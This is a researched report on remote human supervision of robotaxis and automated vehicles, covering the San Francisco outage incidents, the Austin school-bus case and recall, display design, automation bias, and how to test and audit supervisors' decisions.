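A stopped robotaxi can delay other people as well as its passengers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, immobilised Waymo vehicles blocked public transport, and one bus or tram lost 41 minutes.

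Three incidents affected the fire department:

- At 2:20 pm, the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get through.
- A Waymo vehicle stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm. The crew's arrival was 40 minutes late.
- Another vehicle blocked a fire unit on its way to a fire reported at 5:32 pm. A dispatcher who had called Waymo to get it moved was still on hold at 5:53 pm.

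The first of these happened more than two and a half hours before requests surged, so a shortage of supervisors probably didn't cause it. The backlog is a more plausible cause of the other two, although the city's records don't show what either vehicle was waiting for. SFMTA warns that the effects of the vehicles are hard to separate from those of the power cut. It also believes its figures are too low, because staff dealing with the emergency had little time to write reports.

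Emergency services also had to wait when they telephoned Waymo. Dispatchers called its emergency line 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. On the same day, they were handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. KQED notes that from July 2026 a California law requires companies to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. Even when a call is answered that quickly, the vehicle still blocks the street until a supervisor or someone at the scene can move it.

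Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly either. The city received most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides. The vehicles still had to get to a parking place or a depot, presumably past more traffic signals that had lost power. An operator therefore has to reduce the number of vehicles on the road while supervisors still have time to help them park. Waymo had started to call some cars back at about 3 pm because its facilities had lost power, but it kept offering rides for almost an hour after the surge in requests began.

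All of this puts pressure on the supervisor to answer quickly. Waymo measures its supervisors by correctness and handling time, and withdraws their certification at once if they make a mistake. The correctness measure and the threat of losing certification encourage care, while the handling-time measure encourages speed. Waymo does not disclose how it weighs the two measures, or whether it relaxes the handling-time target during an emergency.

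If every supervisor takes 10 seconds instead of 20, the queue of 1,000 vehicles clears in 2.4 minutes instead of 4.8. But a supervisor needs about 10 seconds just to understand where everything is. If rushing raised wrong approvals from one to five in 1,000, four more vehicles would set off when they shouldn't, and the traffic jam would be a few minutes shorter. These error rates are also invented, and an operator would have to measure its own.

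A fleet operator can reduce the pressure on a remote supervisor by not showing her how many vehicles are waiting. Managers need that number because they can call in colleagues or take vehicles off the road, but the supervisor can only respond to it by looking less carefully at the street she is assessing.

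## What the person needs to know

A supervisor can judge only what she sees on her screen. An in-car driver can see the whole street, but she may have been reading when the lorry came into view. Both need the same six pieces of information to decide responsibly whether the vehicle should cross the line.

| What she needs to know | In-car driver | Remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule applies here, and its exceptions | Sees the solid line, but may not know the local law | Needs the local rule on the screen |
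| Why the vehicle can't continue | Sees the lorry, but not how the software has classified it | Needs the classification and a recording of the last minute or two |
| The proposed manoeuvre | Has to work it out herself if she takes over | Needs the path drawn to scale, including where it ends |
| Who could be hurt | Sees and hears most people nearby | Sees and hears only what the cameras and microphones pick up |
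| What the sensors can't see | Can lean or get out to look, but doesn't know where the sensors are blind | Needs the hidden areas marked |
| What happens if the vehicle waits | Sees the queue in her mirrors and may hear a siren | Needs a rear view, sound and a map |

The rule should appear in words that the supervisor can read in two seconds, such as "Solid line, no exception for obstructions". A message like "Path crosses lane marking" isn't enough, because the supervisor can't tell from it whether crossing is an offence on this street.

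A label such as "obstacle" shows the supervisor how the software has classified the lorry, but she has to find out whether the classification is right. A recording is better evidence. If it shows that the lorry has not moved for 90 seconds while a traffic light further on has turned green twice, the lorry isn't waiting for that light. A driver who spent those 90 seconds reading doesn't know this either, so the car should give her the same information.

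The consequences of waiting are easy to overlook because they mostly happen behind the vehicle. Suppose a bend hides the lorry until drivers are 80 m away, and the automated vehicle, which is 5 m long, has stopped 10 m short of the lorry. A driver who comes round the bend sees the back of the vehicle 65 m ahead. At 50 km/h she needs 46 m to stop comfortably, made up of 14 m in one second of reaction time and 32 m of gentle braking. Each car that joins the queue takes up about 7 m, so once three have arrived, the next driver has only 44 m and must brake harder.

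The safety reason that the European expert group requires may therefore appear while the supervisor is studying the lorry. She needs a rear camera to count the cars and a map to see how close the end of the queue is to the bend.

### How much road has to be clear

The vehicle must cover 30 m in the oncoming lane. It should do this slowly, at no more than 20 km/h, because somebody may step out from in front of the lorry. If it starts from a standstill, accelerates at a and then holds a top speed of v, the time it needs for a distance s is

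t = s/v + v/(2a)

With a = 1.5 m/s² and v = 5.56 m/s (20 km/h), this gives 5.4 + 1.85, or about 7.25 seconds. A vehicle that kept accelerating would save almost a second, but it would finish the 30 m at 34 km/h.

In 7.25 seconds, an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 100 m. The clear stretch must also include the 30 m that the vehicle itself drives towards that car. If u is the speed of the oncoming car, g the age of the view when the vehicle pulls out, and m a safety margin, the necessary distance is

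D = s + u(t + g) + m

Without a margin, D is about 130 m if the view is up to date. A margin of two seconds adds 28 m. If the view is five seconds old, the oncoming car may already be 69 m closer than it looks. The table gives D for different speeds of the oncoming car, without a margin and rounded to the nearest 10 m.

| Speed of the oncoming car | View up to date | View five seconds old |
|---|---|---|
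| 30 km/h | 90 m | 130 m |
| 50 km/h | 130 m | 200 m |
| 70 km/h | 170 m | 270 m |

The supervisor's view is out of date by the time she decides, mostly because of the time she spends looking and thinking. Latency adds only a fraction of a second. If she took 20 seconds to approve a particular gap, she would need to have seen more than 400 m of clear road, which is rarely possible on a town street. This is another reason to let the vehicle choose the gap.

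The supervisor can still judge how far ahead the road is visible, because a bend 90 m ahead will be in the same place when the vehicle pulls out. With 90 m of visible road, passing is too risky unless oncoming traffic is travelling at 30 km/h or less, and even then there is no margin.

### What the lorry hides

On a straight street, the lorry itself blocks most of the view. Suppose the lanes are 3.25 m wide and the lorry is 2.5 m wide. The lorry and the vehicle both stand in the middle of their lane, and the vehicle has a camera in the middle of its roof, 12 m behind the lorry. The line of sight past the lorry's corner moves 1.25 m sideways over those 12 m. It therefore reaches the middle of the oncoming lane, 3.25 m to the side, after

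12 × 3.25 / 1.25 ≈ 31 m

The lorry can hide an oncoming car completely. A driver in the left-hand seat, about 0.4 m from the middle of the car, can see roughly 40 m along the middle of the oncoming lane, or somewhat more if she leans towards the window. A camera on the left side of the vehicle, 0.9 m from the middle, has a view of about 80 m. All of these distances are well short of the 130 m needed.

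The vehicle would have to move 1.25 m to the left before its roof camera had a clear view straight along the side of the lorry. If the vehicle is 1.9 m wide, this would put more than half a metre of it over the line, so it would have to start breaking the rule to check whether breaking it is safe.

Before she approves the manoeuvre, a supervisor should know that the vehicle will edge out and stop with one corner in the oncoming lane, and that it may then have to go back. If the screen shows the path as one smooth curve round the lorry, it leaves this out. Her approval should cover the retreat as well, and she needs to check that nobody has driven up close behind, because then the vehicle can't go back.

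A recording of the approach can show the supervisor whether there is a bend or a side street beyond the lorry, but not what is coming now. From 80 m behind the lorry, the same line of sight reaches the middle of the oncoming lane after 208 m, provided the street is straight from there on.

The display should mark the hidden stretch as unknown, for example by shading it grey. If it looks like an empty lane, the supervisor may assume that the lack of detections means the lane is clear.

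### Cameras, sound and displays

The *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) calls reduced situation awareness a critical problem of remote driving, because the operator perceives the surroundings only through pictures made from sensor data. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) adds that remote drivers have a restricted field of view and can't feel the forces on the vehicle or hear what is around it. A supervisor who only approves manoeuvres still needs to see and hear the vehicle's surroundings, but she doesn't need to feel the vehicle brake.

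A camera with a wider field of view shows less detail for the same number of pixels. At 130 m, a car 1.8 m wide takes up about 0.8 degrees. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels evenly over 120 degrees, the car is 13 pixels wide and a motorcyclist 0.8 m wide is about six. If the vehicle compresses the picture heavily to send it over a mobile network, the motorcyclist may be impossible to distinguish from the background. With a field of 30 degrees, the car is 51 pixels wide, but the picture no longer shows the pavements. The supervisor therefore needs a wide picture to find people near the vehicle and a narrow one to look along the oncoming lane.

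The choice of lens may also affect her judgement of speed. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* cites research in which the field of view affected people's sense of speed. This is another reason to show her an oncoming car's measured speed as a number.

It isn't obvious that more screens would help. Colley and colleagues gave their participants a single monitor for guiding vehicles past road works. They cite an earlier study whose participants had seven monitors and said that one would have been enough. That is an opinion about comfort, and somebody who missed a cyclist on the fourth monitor wouldn't know that she had needed it. Colley and colleagues also warn that their own participants were rather young and worked with a fairly straight road in ideal conditions. Such a road is easier to fit on one screen than a junction.

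Another possibility is a bird's-eye view, which shows the street as if from above. It would make the 30 m path and the lorry's position much easier to understand. Perception software commonly uses this view, but *Revisiting Direct Control* notes that people may find it overwhelming or inferior to ordinary camera pictures. In the paper's field test, 18 people operated a full-size vehicle from a monitor, using camera pictures combined with lidar (distance measurements made with laser light). That is a large group for this field, as a test the paper lists for comparison, with a real vehicle and several camera pictures, had eight people.

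A bird's-eye view can also mislead the supervisor if the software draws it from the objects it has detected. When the sensors miss a motorcyclist, the drawing leaves him out too, with no sign that anything is missing. The supervisor would then be checking the software against its own output, so she should always have the original camera pictures next to the drawing.

These studies provide more evidence on whether people like a display than on what they overlook. In *Guiding, not Driving*, 14 expert remote operators assessed the acceptance and usability of an interface for giving vehicles high-level commands. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* also used standard questionnaires on usability and user experience. A supervisor may find a screen pleasant and easy to use but still miss that a bus has its stop arm out.

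Companies send their supervisors different information. According to Zoox's letter to Senator Markey, its supervisors can access what the automated driving system detects, including sounds, and what it plans to do. Motional's vehicles send the context and a proposed plan, but its supervisors can access only the exterior sensors and cameras. They can't hear the passengers. This protects privacy, but it also means that a passenger can't tell them, for example, that the lorry driver has just walked off with a petrol can. Tesla's supervisors can talk to a passenger who asks for help.

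The driver in the car has the best view, through the windscreen, but she doesn't take in everything at once. The experiments by Lu and colleagues and the study with hidden hazards suggest that she needs roughly eight seconds or more to locate the surrounding cars and anticipate dangers, and longer to judge speeds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 111 m in eight seconds.

Just after looking up, she is likely to misjudge how fast a car is approaching and to overlook a place where a child could be standing. A page of text on the dashboard would make this worse by taking her eyes off the road again. The car would do better to say one or two things aloud, such as "stationary lorry, oncoming car", and leave the rest to her.

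### The school bus in Austin

In one case, a short question left out most of what the person needed. The incident happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published these preliminary findings in March 2026.

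A westbound school bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic, and no central divider. The speed limit is 35 mph (56 km/h). It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

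A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way in the left of the two eastbound through lanes, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a remote supervisor the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane. The supervisor, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and none of them hit anybody.

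Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. The supervisor received a prompt with a factual question, rather than a request for permission to break that law, and answered it incorrectly. As far as the NTSB's account shows, no person decided that the car should pass a school bus with its signals on.

The wording made such an error easier. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that it was some other kind of bus or a school bus with its signals off. Two separate questions would have shown which the supervisor believed, and the software could have compared each answer with its own detections.

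The prompt also left out the consequences of each answer. A wrong "No" sent an empty car past children who were boarding a bus, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept it waiting for about a minute, so the supervisor should have been almost certain before answering "No". A clearer prompt would have been "If you answer No, the car will drive past the bus".

The NTSB has established the sequence of events, the prompt, the answer and the supervisor's location. It has not yet determined the probable cause, and all aspects of the incident remain under investigation. Its preliminary account does not cover what was on the supervisor's screen, how long the supervisor looked at it, or whether the supervisor could answer "I can't tell". It also does not explain how the software weighed the answer against whatever had made the car stop.

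Several explanations are possible. The first three cars to pass the bus drove between it and the Waymo car, so one of them may have briefly blocked the view. If the screen showed a still picture, it may have been taken while the flashing lights were dark, although the stop arms should still have been visible. The supervisor may also have seen four drivers pass the bus and concluded that its signals were off. Other drivers' behavior is often good evidence about an unclear situation, but these four were all breaking the law.

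The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the supervisor had an American driving licence, and whether high latency meant that the supervisor saw an outdated picture. A foreign licence seems an unlikely explanation, because the supervisor was in Michigan and Waymo's supervisors with foreign licences work in the Philippines. Latency also seems unlikely, because the car had stopped for the bus before it sent the prompt, so even a picture several seconds old would probably have shown the signals. The office's remaining question, why the car followed the answer, is more important.

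### Would the vehicle reject bad advice?

The companies generally respond to worries about supervisors' mistakes by saying that the vehicle will not follow dangerous advice. Aurora (2026) told Senator Markey that its lorries would not accept an unsafe recommendation. May Mobility's vehicles can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and Nuro's can override a risky one. Zoox went furthest, writing that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the supervisor had seen an outdated picture. Waymo and Motional made similar claims.

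The senator's office attributes this assurance to all seven companies, which is a generous reading of Tesla's letter. In it, Tesla describes a "safety envelope" for remote actions, which includes limits on speed and acceleration and checks on the connection, but doesn't promise that the car will recognise and refuse bad advice.

The claim is believable for physical obstacles. Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested route because it detected a cyclist about to enter the path. Motional gives the example of an object in the planned path. In both cases the vehicle can check the advice against its own sensors.

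A factual answer is much harder to check. The vehicle sends the question because its software is uncertain or could use more context, so it may have little information to check the answer against. If a supervisor wrongly reports that the lorry has broken down, the vehicle can still avoid pulling out in front of an oncoming car, but it can't detect that the lorry is about to drive off. A collision check would not have stopped the car in Austin either, because the way past the bus may well have been clear. Drivers have to stop for a school bus because a child may run out, and a sensor can't detect a child who is still behind the bus.

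The Austin car followed a wrong answer and broke the law, which casts real doubt on the broad version of the claim but does not disprove the narrower version, that the vehicle won't drive into something it has detected. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an earlier case that came closer to disproving the narrower version. In January 2024, a Waymo robotaxi drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car. There were no reports of injuries.

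A vehicle could keep waiting if one person answers "Yes, it is a school bus with active signals", but require a "No" from two people before it moves. If each wrongly answered "No" once in 1,000 cases, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in a million. In practice their errors would be correlated, because both would see the same camera images and might misread the same dark picture. The second person should therefore get a different view or a longer recording, and should not know the first person's answer.

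Politicians have mostly focused on other issues. In a press release, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced legislation on where supervisors work, how much latency is acceptable, what qualifications supervisors need and what companies must report. A law that covered only these points could leave the Austin prompt unchanged.

### The recall and the new investigation

Waymo's problems with school buses began before January, and some did not involve a supervisor's answer. In October 2025, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove round a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA (2025), the car passed close to children getting off, then passed the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

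In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced one cause to a software release of 20 August 2025. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

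In those cases the software had put two rules in the wrong order. A supervisor might not have helped by confirming that a school bus had its signals on, because the car could have detected this and still moved off.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way. By the time it formally reported the recall on 10 December, Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with the fault, but no collisions. The recall report does not mention remote supervisors.

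The correction didn't end the incidents. When the NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four violations in Austin since the update. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were on the road, but said Waymo refused. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March in which a Waymo car passed a bus in Austin, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

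Waymo argues in its defence that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week and do better than human drivers. Human drivers in the Austin district used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, though the district says it has reduced the number. The comparison is relevant, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But the Waymo car had already correctly stopped, and went wrong only after consulting a person.

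On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. In one incident in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

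NHTSA will assess the correction and look for the causes of the later incidents, so its query covers the software as well as anything supervisors did. It is unclear how many of those incidents followed a supervisor's answer. Even for those that did, the remedy may include new software. For example, Waymo could split the prompt into two questions, or keep the car stopped while its cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the supervisor answers.

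## Testing whether people decide well

A supervisor with a clear picture and half a minute to study it can still approve the wrong manoeuvre. She may trust the vehicle's proposal too much, hurry because other vehicles are waiting, or have stopped looking carefully because the last two hundred proposals were sound. An operator can find out how often this happens only by giving supervisors some proposals they should refuse.

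### Accepting the machine's proposal

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research on aviation and on monitoring tasks shows that people overlook problems a system fails to flag and also act on its wrong advice. A supervisor might miss a loose cable because the path on her screen runs straight over it. She might also approve passing a lorry that the vehicle has labelled "broken down" when it is only waiting in a queue.

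Small differences in effort seem to affect people's decisions. In an experiment cited in the same report, 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a supervisor can approve with one tap but has to choose a reason from a menu to refuse, the operator has made approval more likely.

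When a machine is usually right, its mistakes can do more damage. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), people searched for targets while a headset gave them cues, and correct cues were six times as common as wrong ones. Wrong cues greatly reduced accuracy. Some participants may have followed the cues blindly, while others may have distrusted them and relied on their own imperfect search. The study did not involve driving, but a vehicle's proposals would have to be right far more often than six times in seven, so a supervisor would have even less reason to keep checking them.

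Explanations don't necessarily help. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) reports that people recruited online understood 62.5% of a drone mission's status correctly when the drone had decided rightly, but only 23% when it had decided wrongly. Five experts also accepted a wrong action and believed that a person was in the scene. The researchers concluded that the drone's explanations had made the bias worse. A supervisor should therefore see the recording of the lorry before the vehicle's label for it.

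However, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. Trained supervisors may therefore do considerably better than the drone study suggests. But if their employer judges them partly by speed, they have some of the same incentive to finish quickly as the online workers.

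Evidence from driving is scarce. *Automation's Not Perfect But Neither Are We* (2023) describes its online study with 99 people and experiment with 21 as the first systematic investigation of cognitive biases in automated driving. Walch, Woide and colleagues studied whether drivers could approve overtaking on a touchscreen instead of taking over the driving. As in the lorry case, a slower vehicle blocked the way, and it hid oncoming traffic from the automated vehicle. Researchers could use the same set-up to test for automation bias by making some of the proposals to overtake unsafe.

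None of these experiments shows what happens after months of sound proposals. *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) cites earlier research which found that people don't notice how reliable a system is unless somebody tells them or they get feedback. So if a software update made a vehicle's proposals worse, its supervisors might keep approving them at the old rate.

People can also intervene when they don't need to. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* describes an experiment on monitoring automated vehicles remotely. The display had a timer for stationary vehicles and a visual alert that appeared ten seconds after a vehicle stopped. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions. A test that counted only wrong approvals would miss such interventions.

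### Deciding quickly

In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) put 37 people in the role of a remote supervisor. A simulated shuttle bus had stopped at a city junction where the traffic signal had failed. The participants had to find a gap in the traffic and press a button to make the bus turn left. Each did this 24 times, across three camera views, with and without fog, and with and without boxes drawn around other road users.

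The faster people decided, the more collisions there were. Fog also increased collisions. It cut visibility to 25 m, a distance a car at 40 km/h covers in 2.25 seconds. The boxes reduced collisions and largely cancelled the effect of the fog, but people took longer to decide with them. Schrank and colleagues recommend that operators set no time limits and avoid giving supervisors urgent tasks.

This is good advice, though the experiment supports it only indirectly. The researchers set no deadline, so they didn't test time pressure itself. Some gaps were too short, and anyone who took the first of these both decided quickly and risked a collision, so impatience may explain part of the result. The participants were mostly young drivers who liked technology, and a collision had no real consequences for them. They also had to choose the gap themselves, which a supervisor can leave to the vehicle.

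It is less clear whether being rushed makes people accept more wrong proposals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns pathologists working with AI, calls the evidence ambiguous and suggests the effect may depend on the task.

Some studies of remote supervision don't measure whether the decision was right. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml had 18 people deal with six filmed traffic situations in three ways. Labelling the obstacle, which resembles answering a factual question about the lorry, took 28 seconds on average. Drawing a path took 34 seconds and setting waypoints took 36, but the differences were not statistically significant. At 28 seconds per answer, 70 supervisors would need 6.7 minutes to clear 1,000 simultaneous requests, compared with the 4.8 minutes calculated earlier for 20-second answers.

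Participants became faster with practice, so 28 seconds may be too pessimistic for professionals. Nick and colleagues measured time, workload and usability, so a participant could have done very well on speed by labelling every obstacle "static" after five seconds, whether or not the label was right.

### A test that includes bad proposals

A good test uses pairs of scenes that look alike but need opposite answers. For example, one scene could show a lorry with its hazard lights on and its driver sitting on the kerb, and the other could show the lorry as the last vehicle in a queue at a red light. Similar pairs could show a faulty traffic light and a slow one, or a police officer and a passer-by trying to help.

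Before the test, a panel of traffic lawyers and safety engineers should agree on the right answers, with all the information and as much time as they need. Scenes they can't agree on should not be scored. The right answer depends on which rule applies. Passing the lorry on an empty street just to save time can be right under the German Road Traffic Act but wrong under the European expert group's recommendation.

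The testers then vary the time allowed and the information shown. They could set limits of 5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds and no limit, and combine each with a still picture, live video, or live video plus a recording and a rear view, for a total of 15 combinations. No participant should see the same scene twice, because they might remember the answer. If 30 people each judge 60 scenes, they make 1,800 decisions, or 120 for each combination. In half of these, breaking the rule should be unwarranted.

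People who know that half the proposals are bad will probably check them all carefully. To find out whether people grow careless, the testers also need long sessions in which a bad proposal appears only after fifty or a hundred good ones. The participants should have other work to do between requests, as they would in a control room.

Tests can also measure how much the vehicle's proposal influences the supervisor's decision. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a method from medical research that counts how often people start with the right answer and then change it after seeing wrong advice. A supervisor would first judge the scene without the vehicle's proposal and then again with it. But making up her mind first may protect her from the proposal's influence, so the method could underestimate it.

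A single percentage of correct answers would hide the most important result. Suppose a vehicle sends 1,000 requests to break a rule, and the breach is warranted in 900 of them and unwarranted in 100. Suppose also that a wrong approval does 99 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The error rates in this table are invented.

| Who decides | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Correct answers | Total harm |
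|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who approves everything | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 9,900 |
| Fairly careful person | 10 | 90 | 90.0% | 1,080 |
| Very careful person | 2 | 90 | 90.8% | 288 |
| Vehicle alone | 5 | 45 | 95.0% | 540 |
| Vehicle that always waits | 0 | 900 | 10.0% | 900 |

The person who approves everything gives as many correct answers as the fairly careful person but does nine times as much harm. The vehicle that decides alone gives the most correct answers, but the very careful person does about half as much harm as that vehicle. Even the fairly careful person does slightly worse than a vehicle that never moves. A person who makes 90 wrong refusals does better than the vehicle that never moves only if she wrongly approves at most eight of the 100 unwarranted breaches.

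Every test should include a vehicle that decides alone and one that waits, both facing the same scenes as the people. The scenes should come from real requests for help sent by vehicles. The software may need no help on ordinary trips, so a comparison there is weak evidence about the cases in which it does.

The results should also show how long the slowest people took. If 5% of answers arrive after the time budget has run out, an operator with 1,000 requests a day gets 50 late answers daily, however short the average time is. Testers should count people who never answered as well, because leaving them out makes the times look shorter than they are.

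### How many trials are enough

Suppose that people refuse all 300 unwarranted breaches in a test. The operator still can't conclude that they never approve one. If the true rate of wrong approvals is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, follows from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately p = 3/n

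If people make no wrong approvals in 300 trials, the upper limit p is about 1%. A single wrong approval raises it to about 1.6%. At a 1% error rate, 1,000 requests a day for unwarranted breaches would lead to 10 wrong approvals a day. If only one in ten of the 1,000 requests proposed an unwarranted breach, there would be one wrong approval a day, or 365 a year.

Showing that the rate of wrong approvals is below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 trials without one. At half a minute each, the trials would take 250 hours, which is feasible for a large company.

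The formula assumes independent trials, but 300 decisions by ten people are not independent, because one person may be careless in all her trials and the other nine in none. If all ten are careful, the same formula with n = 10 shows that up to a quarter of future supervisors could still be careless. At least if the aim is to predict how careful the next recruit will be, it is therefore better to test 100 people three times each than ten people thirty times each.

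Testing supervisors on rare cases requires planting those cases deliberately. If an operator has 20 supervisors and receives 1,000 requests a day, a dangerous type of scene that occurs once in 10,000 requests will appear about every ten days, and each supervisor will see it about once in 200 working days. Collecting 300 such cases from normal service would take more than eight years.

If the operator instead adds one artificial case a day to each supervisor's queue, it will have 300 cases after 15 days. Each case looks like any other request, but no vehicle acts on the answer, so a mistake harms nobody. Supervisors should know that such cases exist but not be able to recognise them. Knowing this will make them more careful, which is useful but slightly distorts the measurement. The operator should stop adding cases when real vehicles are queuing.

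A manufacturer can hardly show a private customer a dangerous proposal to see whether she accepts it, so it has to test in-car drivers in simulators and on test tracks, where they know they are being tested.

### Training and qualification

In Germany, § 14 of the ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires the person acting as technical supervision to have a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. She must also have completed the manufacturer's training, hold a driving licence for the class of vehicle, and be reliable. More than three penalty points on her driving record disqualify her.

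She may use helpers, who need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade instead of a degree. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and the training ends with a practical test that includes simulated faults. Helpers with the right licence may approve manoeuvres, so an operator could have one engineer and many helpers who make most of the decisions about whether to break a traffic rule.

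An engineer is better prepared to understand why a sensor has failed, but her degree less obviously helps her decide whether a lorry has broken down or a bend is too close. Section 14 doesn't require any test of such judgements, although a manufacturer could easily add them to the helpers' practical test.

One of its other rules may reduce automation bias. Before the supervisor lets a vehicle leave a minimal risk condition, she must investigate what caused the stop and whether it was necessary. This makes her look at the situation herself before she approves anything. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the operator must remove it at once, and the supervisor investigates afterwards.

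American companies set their own requirements. Aurora asks for a US driving licence and at least five years of driving history, and Tesla asks for a US licence held for at least three years. May Mobility strongly prefers people with a relevant degree and experience of automated vehicles. Its trainees practise in simulations, pass a standardised assessment, and then work under supervision, first on private roads and later on public ones. Motional's training takes about 60 days.

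Waymo tests its supervisors separately for each type of request, partly with recordings of real events, and retrains them every six months. In 2025 the testing organisation TÜV SÜD audited the programme, spending several days at one of Waymo's centres, and confirmed that Waymo followed an industry guideline on remote assistance. This is useful evidence about training and procedures, but it doesn't show how often supervisors are wrong. None of the seven companies gave an error rate in their letters to Senator Markey.

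Private drivers receive no comparable training for supervising a level 2 or level 3 system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand what a system can do, based on a case study of Tesla. In the lorry example, a driver would need to know at least that the car can misclassify a queue and that agreeing to a path may send her into the oncoming lane.

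### Supervisors in another country

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with supervisors abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of supervisors had no US driving licence. Motional also had a few supervisors without a US licence, because a physical disability prevented them from getting one. No federal standard covers supervisors' location or licensing.

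Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that all the company's supervisors must have a driving licence. This is true but omits that those in the Philippines need only a Philippine one. They must also speak English at an upper intermediate level (B2), and Waymo trains them in local road rules.

The senator's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one because road rules differ. This is a fair point, since someone who has never driven in the United States may not know how serious it is to pass a school bus with its stop arm out. But rules also differ between American states, and the supervisor who answered wrongly in the Austin school bus case was in Michigan. A licence shows that a person once learned the rules of one place. A test on the rules of the city where the supervised vehicles drive would be better evidence, and supervisors could take it from anywhere.

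People in the dispute tend to overlook one advantage of working abroad, the time difference. When it is 2 a.m. in San Francisco, it is late afternoon or early evening in Manila, so someone there can handle the overnight requests without working at night. In the United States, Aurora's supervisors work 12-hour shifts, including night shifts.

Waymo reserves more complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions and emergency crews, for staff in the United States. That division makes sense, but a simple task can still have serious consequences, as with the yes-or-no question in Austin. An operator should therefore assign requests according to how much harm a wrong answer could do, and compare its centres' results on planted tests before deciding which centre gets them.

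### Monitoring decisions in service

Several companies already review samples of their supervisors' work. At Tesla, experienced staff audit random requests to judge whether the supervisor acted correctly. A supervisor who lacked some knowledge stops taking requests until she has had more coaching. Waymo's team leaders use sampled events in monthly coaching sessions. May Mobility's managers watch supervisors during their shifts, and the company turns poorly handled requests into simulations for training.

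Small random samples find few errors. Suppose supervisors approve 1,000 manoeuvres a day and 1% of the approvals are wrong. A reviewer who checks 20 approvals a day will find, on average, one wrong approval every five days, out of about 50. She should therefore check every approval of the most dangerous manoeuvres, such as entering a junction on red, and sample the rest.

The reviewer should make her own decision before she sees the supervisor's answer. Otherwise she may be as inclined to accept that answer as the supervisor was to accept the vehicle's proposal. She also shouldn't know how the manoeuvre ended. If a supervisor let a vehicle pull out when too little of the road was visible, the approval was wrong even if the vehicle met nobody. The sample should also include some refusals, since a supervisor could avoid every wrong approval by refusing everything.

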